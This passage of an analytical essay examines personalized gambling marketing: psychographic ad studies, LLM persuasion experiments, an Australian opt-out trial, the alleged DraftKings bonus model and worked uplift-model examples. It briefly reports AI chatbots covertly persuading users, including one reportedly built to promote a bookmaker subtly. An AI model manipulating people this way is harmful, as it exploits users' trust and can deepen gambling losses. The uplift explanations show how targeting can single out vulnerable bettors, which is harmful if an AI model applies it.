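The third campaign is the closest to what a bookmaker might do, because it added personality to existing behavioral targeting. A games company was advertising a puzzle game to people who liked similar games. The researchers found that this audience was unusually introverted, and replaced the company's loud slogan with "Phew! Hard day? How about a puzzle to wind down with?" The new text brought 15% more installs per person reached. The campaign tested the gentler text only on this introverted audience, so it might have been a better ad for anyone, though Matz and colleagues report evidence that this doesn't fully explain the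 increase.

Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018), in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity*, objected that these weren't true randomized experiments. The researchers who ran them chose the audiences and the ads, but Facebook's software selected which members of each audience saw which ad, and it favors people it predicts will respond. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026), a later experiment on social media comments, calls this problem divergent delivery.

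Suppose two ads work equally well. Regular online shoppers buy at a rate of 50 per 100,000 and everyone else at 5 per 100,000. If the software happens to show ad A to a group with 20% regular shoppers and ad B to a group with 10%, ad A will produce 14 purchases per 100,000 and ad B 9.5. Ad A looks 47% better, nearly the size of the gain in the beauty campaign, though the same people would have bought after seeing ad B.

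In their *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz and colleagues agreed that such software can distort field studies but thought it unlikely to explain their results. They have some support, because each beauty ad did better with its own audience. To cause that pattern, the software would have had to find likelier buyers for each ad in its matching audience than in the other. Software that learns from early responses might do that, though. The 54% is therefore good evidence of what a matched campaign achieved on Facebook but weaker evidence that the matched words changed anyone's decision.

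Advertisers may not care about the difference. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025) warns that platforms' comparisons of ads don't support the causal conclusions that a randomized experiment does. It still advises advertisers to use them if, like a bookmaker, they would only want to know which ad will do best on the same platform with the same settings.

### Tailoring by language models

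Writing a separate ad for each personality used to take a lot of copywriting. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT and its predecessor GPT-3 write the ads, with prompts as short as "Write an iPhone ad for someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic". They tested 33 matching effects across 1,788 participants, and 30 went in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant. Ads matched to openness and extraversion worked fairly consistently, but ads matched to agreeableness didn't work.

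Their last experiment was the most realistic. ChatGPT wrote each person an ad based on their most pronounced trait, and the researchers compared it with a generic ad also written by ChatGPT. People who first saw the personalized ad for a weekend in Rome said they would spend $117 more on the trip. For Nike sneakers the difference was $5 and not significant. Matz and colleagues suggest that a trip offers more to tailor, since an ad can stress nightlife for one person and museums for another. Betting might resemble the trip, since a bookmaker can present the same bet as a night with friends, a test of knowledge or a chance at a large win.

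These are answers to survey questions, and no one paid for anything. The results were also weaker for willingness to pay than for opinions of the ad. In a preregistered experiment in which each person saw only one version of an ad, people rated matched ads as more persuasive, but the amount they said they would pay didn't differ significantly.

Experiments on political messages have found less evidence that tailoring helps. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) gave people's data to GPT-4, which wrote each person a political message in real time. The messages changed opinions, but the tailored ones did no better than untailored ones. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, they noted that they had tailored on demographic attributes with a single model and a single style of prompt, and said they expected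 other experiments to find an advantage for tailoring. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that neither customized messages nor messages that drew people into an exchange were clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, found a larger effect. They had 900 Americans debate topics such as school uniforms for ten minutes against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents knew the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. With this information, GPT-4 had 81% higher odds than a human opponent of moving the participant toward its side. Without it, GPT-4's odds were 22% higher, which was not statistically significant. Human opponents who had the same information did no better than those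 who didn't.

The 81% combines the advantage of GPT-4 over a person with the advantage of having the facts. The second matters for tailoring. The two estimates imply that having the facts raised GPT-4's odds by about half, and the difference was only just significant (p = 0.04). The 81% is also uncertain and could be anywhere from 26% to 161%.

*The levers of political persuasion* (Hackenburg et al., Science, 2025) reports a much larger set of experiments, in which nearly 77,000 people talked with 19 language models about political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect by up to 51%, and better prompts raised it by up to 27%, while personalization added much less.

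Tailoring matters in some experiments and hardly at all in others, partly because they compare tailored messages with different alternatives. An ad written for extraverts may put introverts off, so an ad matched to introverts can easily beat it with that audience. Beating a competent general ad is harder. In the 2017 campaigns, the gain from matched ads was 54% over mismatched ads but 15% over a company's ordinary ad. Language models write competent general messages, which leaves less for tailoring to add.

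The kind of information probably matters as well. A person's age and education are weak guides to which argument for a policy would persuade them. Salvi and colleagues did find an effect with such information, and they suspect that GPT-4 used it to choose which issues to raise, since its writing style hardly changed. But given the larger experiments, their estimate is probably somewhat high. None of these studies gave a model a long record of how one person has responded to similar offers, which bookmakers have.

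### From opinions to bets

Two experiments from 2026 measured more than the change in opinion immediately after a message. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026), people used a chatbot that covertly argued against their opinion on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for a single openly persuasive conversation.

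The donation result is the closest of these to gambling because AI got people to hand over real money. But the comparison was between AI and human fundraisers, so it doesn't show how much tailoring contributed. Giving once to a charity also isn't much like betting three times a week.

The eight-week experiment is relevant to chatbots meant to promote a bookmaker subtly, as Sportsbet's imitation commentator reportedly was. If betting works like political opinion, a chatbot that openly recommends a bet would have far more influence than one that only hints at it. But the comparison may not hold, because the people in the experiment already disagreed with the chatbot's argument, while a regular bettor has no objection to betting for a chatbot to overcome.

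The most important difference between the two settings may be that a political message has to change someone's mind, while a bookmaker's message only has to make a bet tonight more likely. The bookmaker's message usually reaches a person who likes betting, has an account and may have money in it. Good timing or a $10 bonus could prompt a bet without any persuasive skill, so weak results for tailored political arguments give little reassurance about tailored betting offers. Strong results for AI persuasion don't show that tailored betting offers work either, because people can change a survey answer without risking any money.

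Telling people about the tailoring doesn't seem to protect them. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, showed people pop-up warnings alongside political ads tailored to their personality, and the ads kept their persuasive advantage. In Matz and colleagues' 2024 experiments, matching also worked about equally well when participants knew that an AI had written the ads for particular personalities. A label such as "AI picked this bet for you" would probably have little effect.

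### Texts, emails and free bets

Research on gambling marketing mostly concerns offers and messages that operators already send. *What is the impact of sports‐related gambling advertising on gambling behaviour?*, a systematic review, describes a study by Browne and colleagues in which Australian bettors repeatedly reported the marketing they had seen and the bets they had planned and placed. Bettors who encountered more advertising and inducements (bonuses or discounts that prompt a bet) were more likely to bet and spent more. The link was especially notable for direct messages, television ads and stake-back offers, which refund a losing stake. Among people who bet on races, exposure to marketing was also associated with spending more than they had intended.

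In *The association between gambling marketing and unplanned gambling spend*, Wardle, Critchlow and colleagues (2022) found that about a third of British sports bettors, and most of those with gambling problems, said marketing had prompted them to spend when they hadn't planned to. Bettors who received direct marketing were more likely to say this. The survey didn't measure how much they spent.

An inducement can be good value for a customer who uses it and then stops betting. In Weisser's example, a 25% profit boost raises the winnings on a $50 bet from $100 to $125. If the bookmaker's usual edge is 5%, the boosted bet earns the customer about $5.40 on average. The bookmaker recovers this once the customer has staked another $108 at the usual edge. The offer therefore makes money only from customers who go on to bet more than they otherwise would. Operators can look for these customers with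 an uplift model, which predicts how much an offer would change a person's behavior.

Brown, Donnachie and colleagues (2025), in *Changes and continuities in gambling careers during the COVID-19 pandemic*, interviewed 16 regular sports bettors in Britain in 2020 and 13 of them again in 2021. Those without gambling problems often said they took little notice of marketing, though a phone notification or a run of television ads sometimes led them to bet. Several of those at moderate risk or with gambling problems felt inundated by marketing.

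One man, whose betting shop had closed, opened an online account to get free bets. He put £10 on a horse, used the free bets on "something silly like virtual racing", lost, and then sneaked away from his partner to deposit more. Another had made it as hard as he could for himself to gamble and resisted the texts for a while, but started again after what he called "one text message too much". A third participant with gambling problems stopped for a period during the first lockdown, when a change in daily routine meant seeing fewer gambling ads.

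The man who gave in to the texts believed the companies knew about his weakness. They may have, but his account can't show it, because someone who is trying to quit will notice every message, including those sent to all customers. The group interviewed was also small, and the pandemic had left many of them bored at home. The interviews are better evidence of how a message can lead to a relapse than of how often that happens.

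In all of these studies, the direction of cause is unclear. Operators send more offers to people who bet more, so bettors who get more messages would bet more even if the messages did nothing. *AI Personalization and Its Influence on Online Gamblers' Behavior*, by Mihai, Aleca and Iordache (2025), doesn't solve this problem, because it compares betting records from 2016 and 2021 and has no data on which customers received personalized content. Much else changed in those five years, including the start of the pandemic, and Mihai and colleagues say they can't draw causal conclusions about AI.

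### A trial of opting out

The strongest evidence comes from an Australian experiment reported in *Direct gambling marketing, direct harm* (2026). Rockloff, Browne and colleagues recruited 400 regular sports and race bettors who were willing to stop receiving direct marketing. They randomly assigned about 60% to opt out of emails, texts, app notifications and calls from every bookmaker they had an account with, and to send proof, such as a screenshot. The rest carried on as usual. In August 2023, during the football season, participants completed a survey every 48 hours for two weeks, reporting how many bets they had placed, how much they had wagered, and which of ten short-term harms they had experienced, such as feeling distressed about their betting.

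| Average per person | Kept receiving marketing (131 people) | Opted out (96 people) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bets over two weeks | 12.5 | 9.6 | −23% |
| Amount wagered over two weeks | A$185.50 | A$113.40 | −39% |
| Harms reported per survey | 0.77 | 0.25 | −67% |

All three differences were statistically significant. The amount wagered fell by more than the number of bets, so the average stake also fell, from about A$14.80 to A$11.80. Both groups bet most on weekends, so marketing seems to have increased betting on the usual days without adding new betting days.

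Someone who wagers A$72 less in two weeks saves about A$3 on average at a house edge of 4.5%, or A$12 at the 17% edge of a four-leg parlay. Reported harm fell far more than these small savings would suggest. Perhaps the messages distress people, or a few people avoided large losses. But participants knew they had opted out, and someone who has taken a step to control their betting may feel better about it however much they bet.

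The trial's main weakness is that Rockloff and colleagues excluded 151 people, more than half of the group told to opt out, because they didn't send proof. Nobody in the other group had to do anything comparable. People who track down every account, unsubscribe from each and take screenshots are probably more organized than average, or keener to cut down.

The result could arise this way even if opting out had no effect. In that case, everyone told to opt out would have averaged the same 12.5 bets as the comparison group. Since the 96 who complied averaged 9.6, the 151 who didn't would have averaged about 14.3. That is about 50% more, which is a large difference but not an absurd one. The two groups in the final comparison looked similar beforehand in age, gender and scores on the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI). However, 70% of those who kept receiving marketing bet on races at least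 weekly, compared with 59% of those who opted out.

Comparing everyone told to opt out with everyone else, whether or not they complied, would have avoided this problem. Rockloff and colleagues also didn't register their analysis in advance, relied on self-reports, and didn't ask about casino games or slot machines, where people may have moved some of their spending. The gap in the number of bets narrowed over the two weeks, but the gaps in spending and harm didn't narrow significantly.

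In one respect, the trial may understate the effect of a complete stop, because some people who opted out probably still received offers through accounts they had forgotten or from tipsters whom bookmakers pay to recruit customers. Direct marketing plausibly increases betting, which fits the earlier surveys, but the estimates of 23%, 39% and 67% are probably too high.

### Behavior compared with personality

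The trial tested direct marketing as a whole. The messages that people stopped receiving would have included general promotions as well as any offers chosen for them, so no one knows how much of the effect came from targeting. A test of behavioral targeting would need to send some customers offers chosen from their own records and send others the same offers at random.

Even so, the evidence in gambling is stronger for targeting by behavior. Bookmakers send texts and bonus bets to people they know are bettors, and studies of real bettors link these messages to more bets, unplanned spending and harm. According to the NSW Government's *New research on wagering marketing and its impact on gambling harm*, which summarizes the wider Australian project, direct offers of bonus bets and matched deposits carried the greatest risk. Operators already base offers on behavior, as Tabcorp does with its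 daily in-app offers.

The psychographic evidence comes from beauty products, puzzle games, phones and politics. The percentage gains look large, but they start from a low base because most people who see a shop's Facebook ad don't buy anything. In the beauty campaign, matching produced about five extra purchases per 100,000 women. If the Australian estimate were right, direct marketing to 100,000 regular bettors would produce about 290,000 extra bets in two weeks. This comparison favors direct marketing because regular bettors bet often anyway, but they are also the people a bookmaker has as customers. Matching words to personality might do more to attract new customers than to get existing ones to bet more.

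None of these experiments matched a bet or a betting ad to the reader's personality. In 2017, Matz and colleagues described a possible misuse in which a casino could aim ads at people with traits associated with pathological gambling. They tested consumer products partly because these were less ethically controversial. Rockloff and colleagues describe only a few experiments on gambling advertising of any kind, and those typically varied how many ads people saw, not how well the ads suited them. A bookmaker could run such a test in a week by sending two versions of a message to random halves of its customers, and would not have to publish the result.

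## Systems trained to maximize customer losses

Operators can test offers on live customers without telling anyone outside the company. One such test became public on September 19, 2026, when the New York Times published an investigation into DraftKings. A former analyst described a 2023 model that chose which online casino players should get bonuses, and two other former employees said they had warned that this kind of targeting could exploit problem gamblers. DraftKings replied that such tools are ordinary marketing.

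### From past bets to a bonus

Take an invented online casino that hands out $10 bonuses every week. Its system might work in five steps:

1. It collects each player's recent record: sessions, stakes, losses, deposits and earlier bonuses used.
2. A learning program compares thousands of old records with what those players lost in the week after a bonus, and adjusts a formula until its predictions fit.
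3. Every Monday the formula turns each current player's record into a score, such as $46 of expected losses if the person gets a bonus.
4. A cut-off turns the scores into decisions. Players above it get the bonus, and players below it get less or nothing.
5. Before relying on the model, the casino tries it on live customers. The model chooses who gets bonuses in one random half, and the old rule chooses in the other.

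Suppose the test splits 20,000 players evenly between the old rule and the model, and each costs the casino $4 a player in bonuses. Players lose an average of $55 a week under the old rule and $62 under the model. The casino earns an extra $70,000 a week from the model's 10,000 players, so the model passes the test.

The average would be the same whether every player lost $7 more or 100 players lost $700 more and nobody else's losses changed. The casino's records would show which of these happened, but the test doesn't require anyone to check them.

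### Prediction and uplift

A plain prediction estimates how much a player will lose. An uplift model estimates how much an offer would change that loss, compared with making no offer:

uplift = expected loss with the offer − expected loss without it

For the casino, a bonus is worth sending if the uplift exceeds its cost. The two methods can rank the same players quite differently, as in this invented week with a bonus that costs $10:

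| Player | Expected loss without a bonus | Expected loss with a bonus | Uplift | Casino's gain after the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays heavily every week | $200 | $203 | $3 | −$7 |
| Plays now and then | $5 | $7 | $2 | −$8 |
| Plays mostly after payday | $40 | $75 | $35 | $25 |
| Stopped playing a month ago | $0 | $60 | $60 | $50 |

A model that predicts how much each customer will lose ranks heavy gamblers first, even though a bonus would hardly change their losses. An uplift model estimates how much the bonus would increase each customer's losses, so it ranks people who have stopped gambling first.

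Uplift is harder to estimate because nobody can observe the same player in the same week both with and without a bonus. The casino has to compare similar players who did and did not get one, and the comparison is only fair if bonuses were assigned at random. Old records usually don't meet this condition, because operators send more offers to people who already bet more.

A casino that sends bonuses to people who would lose anyway mostly wastes its money. If it uses an uplift model and the model's estimates are right, it sends bonuses to people who will lose more because of them.

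### What former employees describe

Defector's *The Gambling Companies Need Their Customers' Misery* (2026) is the fullest account of the Times investigation outside the newspaper. Data scientists at DraftKings had trained the casino model on historical data, and Jayden Butts, then a data analyst, was assigned to test it on real customers. Each week the model took in a player's recent activity and produced a score that staff called "elasticity", an economics term for how strongly one thing responds to another, such as sales to price. Players with below-average scores were "inelastic", and DraftKings marked them for fewer incentives. Butts said the core question was whether a player would bring in more money than DraftKings gave away to that player, and if so, the company would "open the floodgates".

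When the cut-off is the average, a few very high scores can leave most players below it. If nine players score 10 and one scores 110, the average is 20 and only one player is above it. The "elastic" group may therefore have been a small minority, though the distribution of DraftKings' scores isn't public.

It also isn't clear whether the score measured uplift. The name suggests so, but Butts asked how a player's losses compare with what the player receives, which a plain prediction could answer. *NYT* (Tupikova, 2026), a summary for the gambling trade press, describes a ranking of players by how much they would lose per promotion, which fits either reading.

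DraftKings told three Democratic lawmakers in November that it does not target likely losers, but it withheld its loss and revenue figures, according to *DraftKings Tells Congress It Does Not Target Losing Bettors* (Tupikova, 2026). The denial and Butts's account could both be true. Unskilled sports bettors are more likely to lose than skilled ones, but a slot machine has the same edge over every player. A model that predicts casino losses therefore mostly predicts who will bet a lot, and a company could say that it looks for active players, not losers, while sending bonuses to the same people.

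Nishar (2026), in *DraftKings Is Using AI to Supercharge the Harms of Online Behavioral Advertising*, uses the Times report to support a broader position. Nishar writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that wants to ban all advertising based on people's past behavior. Such a ban would cover a shoe shop's reminders as well as the DraftKings model, so it needs a justification beyond gambling harm.

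The two other former employees said that when they raised the risk to problem gamblers, they were told not to add any protections. Lori Kalani, DraftKings' chief responsible gambling officer, told the Times that the tools were no different from those other companies use to attract people to their products.

A day after the Times story, CBS News' *Sports betting apps prod and entice fans* reported allegations by a former FanDuel employee. As Defector summarizes it, he said the company used customer data to find people taking a break from gambling and entice them back. He also said colleagues knew what they should do about problem gamblers but didn't "want to slow them down from placing a bet". Joe Maloney, president of the Sports Betting Alliance, an industry group, responded that problem gamblers are few and that FanDuel lets customers set their own betting and deposit limits.

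The uplift table shows why people on a break would attract an operator. Their expected loss without an offer is close to zero, so nearly everything they lose afterwards counts as a gain from the offer. Some stopped because the football season ended, and others because they are trying to quit. Unless those trying to quit have excluded themselves or set a limit, the two groups' betting records may look much the same. One of the British bettors interviewed during the pandemic was trying to quit when he gave in to "one text message too much".

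The best-supported claim is that DraftKings' scoring model exists. A named person who tested it has described it, and the company has defended such tools as normal. The claim that staff were to add no protections rests on two former employees, and the claim about people on a break rests on one. Former employees can have grievances, and may not have known about every safeguard in a large company. Nobody outside DraftKings knows how many of the players it scored as elastic had gambling problems. Documents may still come out, because a proposed class action is before a federal court in Massachusetts, according to Law360's *DraftKings Uses AI To Exploit Losing Bettors, Suit Alleges*. ReadWrite's *DraftKings AI* (2026) reports that Massachusetts is also investigating and that Maine is watching.

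### Ten weeks of betting like a problem gambler

*Inside Our $22K Sports Betting Experiment* (Pearson, Riordan Seville and Sussman, 2026) describes how Jake Pearson, a reporter at the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica, tested whether DraftKings and FanDuel would slow him down as his gambling escalated. With more than $20,000 of ProPublica's money, he bet on the two apps for ten weeks around the professional basketball playoffs. He deliberately bet more often, raised his stakes and chased his losses with bigger bets.

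In *I Deliberately Bet Like a Problem Gambler. DraftKings Made Me a VIP* (Pearson and Alcantara, 2026), Pearson started as a $40 bettor and worked up to $1,500 on a single game. About a week in, he lost $1,800 on basketball in one night while chasing his losses. The next day DraftKings emailed him an invitation to its "VIP Showcase", a tryout for the program that gives its biggest bettors perks. He had lost thousands of dollars by the time he saw his first responsible-gambling prompt, and he clicked "I Understand" and kept betting. The prompt appeared because the law required it, not because of how he had been betting.

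In late May he placed 64 bets on French Open tennis in two hours, during which he received a promotion offering boosted profits on tennis. In one weekend he played 500 rounds of blackjack, about half of all the bets he made in the ten weeks. He lost about $10,000 in all.

The test shows that a person can bet this way at DraftKings and receive an invitation toward the VIP program, but not how often that happens. If DraftKings stepped in with 90% of such customers, a single tester would still have a one in ten chance of getting through. Thirty testers who all got through would be much stronger evidence that the company rarely steps in, because that result would have less than a 5% chance of occurring if it stopped even 10% of such customers.

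The test also can't show what prompted the invitation. It may have been the loss, the chasing or just the amount staked, and a customer who calmly staked the same sums and won might have received the same email. The choice may also have come from a fixed rule about weekly stakes, with no machine learning involved. A better test would use pairs of accounts that stake the same amounts on the same schedule, with only one of each pair chasing losses. Outsiders would struggle to run it, because operators verify each customer's identity. Pearson (2026) recounts in *I Investigated the Online Sports Betting Industry. DraftKings Shut Down My Account* that DraftKings closed his account without explanation about a month after the investigation appeared.

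Pearson was also gambling with his employer's money and knew when he would stop. Neither was true of Joe Early, a restaurant manager in his twenties. *He Lost Everything Betting on Sports — Except for VIP Perks at DraftKings* (Pearson, Simani and Park, 2026) reports that Early staked more than a million dollars over two years and lost more than $100,000, roughly a tenth of it. A DraftKings representative invited him three times to try the VIP program. He reached its second-highest tier, and his rewards included steak dinners and a chance to shoot baskets on the Boston Celtics' court.

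On the way up, Early crossed thresholds that DraftKings says it uses to identify potential problem gamblers. The company sent him nearly 300 responsible-gambling messages, about three a week, but Early doesn't remember any of them interrupting his betting, and said promotions were pummeling him at the same time. So DraftKings had signs that he might be in trouble and kept rewarding him. ProPublica profiled Early because his betting went so badly, so his story can't show how many VIP customers end up like him.

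### A model that never sees a diagnosis

A promotion model can single out people with gambling problems even if nobody has recorded who they are. Suppose a casino has 1,000 players, 50 of whom have a gambling problem. A model ranks the players by their predicted extra loss per dollar of bonus, and the casino sends a $10 bonus to the top 100. If 30 of the 50 are in that group, problem gamblers get 30% of the bonuses despite being only 5% of the players.

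| | Players | Get the bonus | Share who get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling problem | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| No gambling problem | 950 | 70 | 7.4% |

A player with a gambling problem is about eight times as likely as other players to get the bonus. The model's data doesn't include diagnoses, but repeated deposits, late-night sessions and quick returns after a loss can serve as proxies because they are more common among people with gambling problems.

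The figure of 30 is an assumption. The table shows what it takes to reach it if scores in both groups follow the same bell curve, but shifted higher for problem gamblers. The gap between the groups is measured in standard deviations, the usual unit for how spread out scores are.

| Gap between the groups' average scores | Problem gamblers among the 100 targets |
|---|---|
| None | 5 |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 10 |
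| 1 standard deviation | 18 |
| 1.7 standard deviations | 30 |

Reaching thirty would take a large gap, but a gap of half a standard deviation is enough to double the share of people with gambling problems among the targets. The British survey of sports bettors gives some reason to expect a gap, since those with gambling problems were the most likely to say that marketing had prompted unplanned spending. The size of the gap in a real casino is unknown. An operator could find out by asking a sample of its targets and a sample of its other customers to fill in the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI).

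Uplift targeting could also exclude the people in the worst trouble. Someone who already loses a whole paycheck every week has no money left to bet, so an uplift model would give that person a low score. Some of the 20 who don't get the bonus may be worse off than the 30 who do.

If the 30 problem gamblers in the example each lose an extra $80 and the other 70 targets each lose an extra $30, the bonuses bring in $4,500, 53% of it from people with a gambling problem. If the casino identified those 30 and replaced them with the next 30 players in the ranking, who would each lose an extra $25, the bonuses would bring in $2,850, or 37% less. A manager whose results depend on the model's revenue therefore has an incentive not to check which targets have a gambling problem.

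### A recommender trained on what players join

Some models in the business aim at losses less directly. In *Personalized Contest Recommendation in Fantasy Sports*, Srilakshmi, Kothari and colleagues (2025) describe a system they built at Dream11, an Indian company. In daily fantasy sports, players pay a fee to enter a contest, pick a team of real athletes for one match, and share a prize pool if their team does well. Each match has many contests with different fees, sizes and prizes. The system, WiDIR (Wide and Deep Interaction Ranker), chooses which ones to show a player in a section called "Specially For You".

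WiDIR predicts which contests a player is most likely to join. Its inputs include the player's average and highest entry fees over recent days, recent winnings, and how many of the contests the player lately joined resemble the one on offer. For training, the developers listed the contests in each match in order of how often the player had joined them, and compared them two at a time. If the system gives a score s to a contest the player joined more often, and s′ to one the player joined less often, the penalty is

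max(0, 1 − s + s′)

If the right contest scores 3 and the other scores 1, there is no penalty, because the right contest is well ahead. If they score 1.2 and 1, the penalty is 0.8, so training pushes the scores further apart. The formula does not depend on whether the player won or lost money.

Srilakshmi and colleagues first measured success on past data, using precision (the share of recommended contests that the player joined) and recall (the share of joined contests that the system had recommended). If the system recommends five contests and the player joins two, both from the list, precision is 40% and recall is 100%. WiDIR beat a simple ranking by prize money and an older machine-learning model on nearly every comparison, except that ranking by prize money did better for the single top recommendation, since most players join the contest with the biggest prize anyway.

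They then ran a six-week live test with four groups of a million players each. One group got no new recommendations, and the other three got recommendations from the prize-money ranking, the older model or WiDIR. This time they measured the number of contests joined, total entry fees paid, and gross gaming revenue, which is normally what players pay in minus what they get back in prizes. WiDIR did best on these measures. The older model beat the prize-money ranking on contests and fees but did poorly on revenue.

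The company trained WiDIR on which contests people chose to join, then judged it in a live test partly on gross gaming revenue, which is the total amount players lose. If WiDIR had persuaded people to enter more contests without raising that revenue, as the older model seems to have done, this would have counted against it in the live test. An operator that uses such a test to decide which model to keep can end up with a system that increases losses, even if it leaves losses out of the training formula.

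The published measures don't cover how the extra losses were spread among players, or whether anyone spent more than they could afford. The training data may also lean toward heavy users. The data contained about a billion entries by roughly 100,000 players over about a year. If those rounded figures are right, the average player entered about 27 contests a day.

Even so, predicting what people join is a better objective than predicting what they lose, because people who join a contest at least wanted to at that moment, and nobody wants to lose. A system trained on Srilakshmi and colleagues' objective would still recommend more contests to someone who couldn't stop, because that person joins so many.

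### When a loss counts as success

Once a company trains or selects a model on customers' losses, a wealthy player who loses $500 on a night out and a player who loses $500 of rent money improve its results equally. Nobody has to intend to exploit the second player. The usual formula is the uplift minus the cost of the bonus, and it has no term for harm. An operator could add one:

score = uplift − cost of the bonus − w × expected harm

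Here w is the weight the operator gives to harm, and leaving out the harm term is the same as setting w to zero. DraftKings staff built a model to predict which customers might develop a gambling problem, so the company could probably have roughly estimated expected harm, but it shelved that work.

Kalani replies that other companies use the same kinds of tools, which is true as far as the method goes. Supermarkets choose who gets a coupon in much the same way, and a restaurant's revenue also comes from its customers. Kalani and Maloney add that people who lose are paying for entertainment, as they would at a concert.

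Gambling is comparable to a restaurant meal for a customer who enjoys a $20 evening and stops, but the comparison gets weaker as stakes rise. A diner who spends ten times as much usually gets more or better food, and stops when full. A blackjack player who raises the stake from $5 to $50 gets the same cards, perhaps with more excitement, at ten times the expected cost, and can go on until the money is gone. A system trained to maximize customer losses is more like a liquor store that ranks its customers by how many extra bottles each coupon would sell. The store would probably send many coupons to people who drink too much, and the fact that supermarkets also use coupons would do little to justify that.

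Bookmakers' treatment of winners also counts against the entertainment argument. CBS News' *Online betting companies lavish losers with rewards while capping winners* describes operators that give extravagant perks to customers who lose large sums while limiting their biggest winners. If the operators were only selling entertainment, they would welcome winners as much as losers. In their defense, skilled bettors cost a bookmaker money, and most companies avoid customers they lose money on, but this means that a bookmaker's good customers are the ones who lose.

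In the example above, problem gamblers were 5% of the players but supplied over half of the extra revenue, so Maloney's point that they are few doesn't settle much either. Severe trouble may also be less rare than he suggests. In a 2026 Siena Research Institute survey cited by ProPublica, about a quarter of people with active sportsbook accounts said they had lost enough on a bet to have trouble meeting their financial obligations. These self-reports don't establish a gambling disorder, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that people are losing for fun.

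In 2024, DraftKings' chief executive, Jason Robins, rejected the argument that AI could make betting more addictive. "There is some onus on the individual," he said (Burleigh, 2024, *DraftKings CEO rebuffs argument that AI could make sports betting more addictive*). Customers do bear some responsibility, because they can ignore a bonus. But an uplift model picks out the customers who are least likely to ignore it, so the company that sends the bonus is partly responsible too.

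Kalani's defense applied to customers who are "betting within their means". An operator could check whether the customers its model selects fit that description by comparing their losses with their incomes. In the invented casino, 30 of the 100 customers could well be betting beyond their means.

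## What generative AI adds

DraftKings' bonus model ranked players by their records and didn't need to write a word to any of them. Generative AI can compose the bet, write the message and answer the customer's questions. The argument that this will add to gambling harm has five premises:

1. Some people come to harm when they bet more often, faster or for larger sums.
2. Generative systems can produce tailored bets and messages for every customer at almost no cost.
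3. Conversation reveals moods, money trouble and motives that betting records leave out.
4. People trust a friendly adviser more than an advertisement.
5. A system that earns a reward for betting volume will learn to use all of this.

The argument depends most on the premise that extra betting causes harm, because the other premises wouldn't matter if it didn't. It depends less on customers confiding in an assistant or trusting it, because bets tailored at low cost could get them to bet more even if they told it nothing about themselves and trusted it no more than a billboard.

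### More betting and more harm

Bankruptcies rose after American states legalized online betting, and slowing down a roulette game cut the amount people staked. Bettors in a study by Stanford IFDM (2026), a Stanford University initiative on financial decision-making, expected to break even but lost 7.5 cents of every dollar they staked, which helps explain why people accept extra bets. At that rate, someone who stakes $200 a month expects to lose nothing but loses $15. If an assistant doubled this person's betting, they would lose another $15 they didn't expect to lose.

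Most people can lose another $15 a month without harm, though, and some would enjoy the extra bets. The experiments on speed and marketing also measured stakes and short-term distress, not gambling disorder. So the premise is well supported for a minority of bettors, and the size of the effect depends on who uses the assistant. Stanford IFDM found the most overoptimism among parlay bettors, and assistants such as AceAI build parlays.

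### Tailoring at almost no cost

Operators have mostly reserved personal attention for big spenders, probably because of cost. Suppose an employee on $30 an hour spends three minutes writing to a customer to suggest a $20 four-leg parlay. The message costs $1.50, and the bet earns the operator $3.40 on average at a 17% edge, so at least 44% of the messages have to produce a bet for the operator to break even. If a language model writes the message for a tenth of a cent, the operator breaks even with one bet per 3,400 messages.

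Software can also react to a match as it happens. *Sports Betting Goes Agentic* gives the example of an agent that sees a tennis player serve an ace and immediately bets that the next serve will be an ace too. An operator could propose microbets at the same speed. Few betting agents have succeeded, and one product, WagerGPT, collapsed because of inflated promises. But Ghaharian, a gambling researcher at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, expects "lots of betting assistance and LLM-based products", according to the Washington Examiner's *AI tools offer earlier detection of problem gambling*.

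Generative AI may add little, mainly because simpler models already produce most of the gain from personalization. A recommender ranks bets for millions of people at low cost, and a template can fill in a customer's name and team. In the invented casino above, a bonus model brought in $4,500 from the 100 players it chose. Suppose 100 players picked at random would have lost an extra $1,500, and suppose personal wording adds 15%, the gain a games company got on Facebook from a rewritten slogan. Choosing the players is then worth $3,000, and the wording $675. Personalization also added little in the political persuasion experiments.

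The objection that generative AI adds nothing to ranking models is stronger for messages than for bets. A recommender can rank only the bets an operator has listed, but an assistant can turn almost any request into a parlay. Customers who requested bets on Twitter paid a margin of 43.7%, and the bookmaker had to agree to quote each one. If an assistant composes similar bets for anyone at any hour, at close to that margin, it adds a kind of bet that a ranking model can't create.

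### What people tell an assistant

Betting records don't show why someone placed a bet, but a customer who types "I need the rent back by Friday" reveals the motive, the money trouble and the deadline.

Software can pick up such signs. Smith, Peters and Reiter (2024), in *Automatic detection of problem-gambling signs from online texts using large language models*, trained a BERT model, an early and fairly small kind of language model, on posts from a large German gambling forum. Human annotators had labeled the posts using diagnostic criteria and common mistaken beliefs about gambling. The model's precision was 0.95, so about 95% of the posts it flagged did show signs of problem gambling. Its F1 score, which combines precision with recall (the share of problem posts that it found), was 0.71:

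F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

This implies that the model caught roughly 57% of problem posts, but it is far weaker than the models behind today's assistants.

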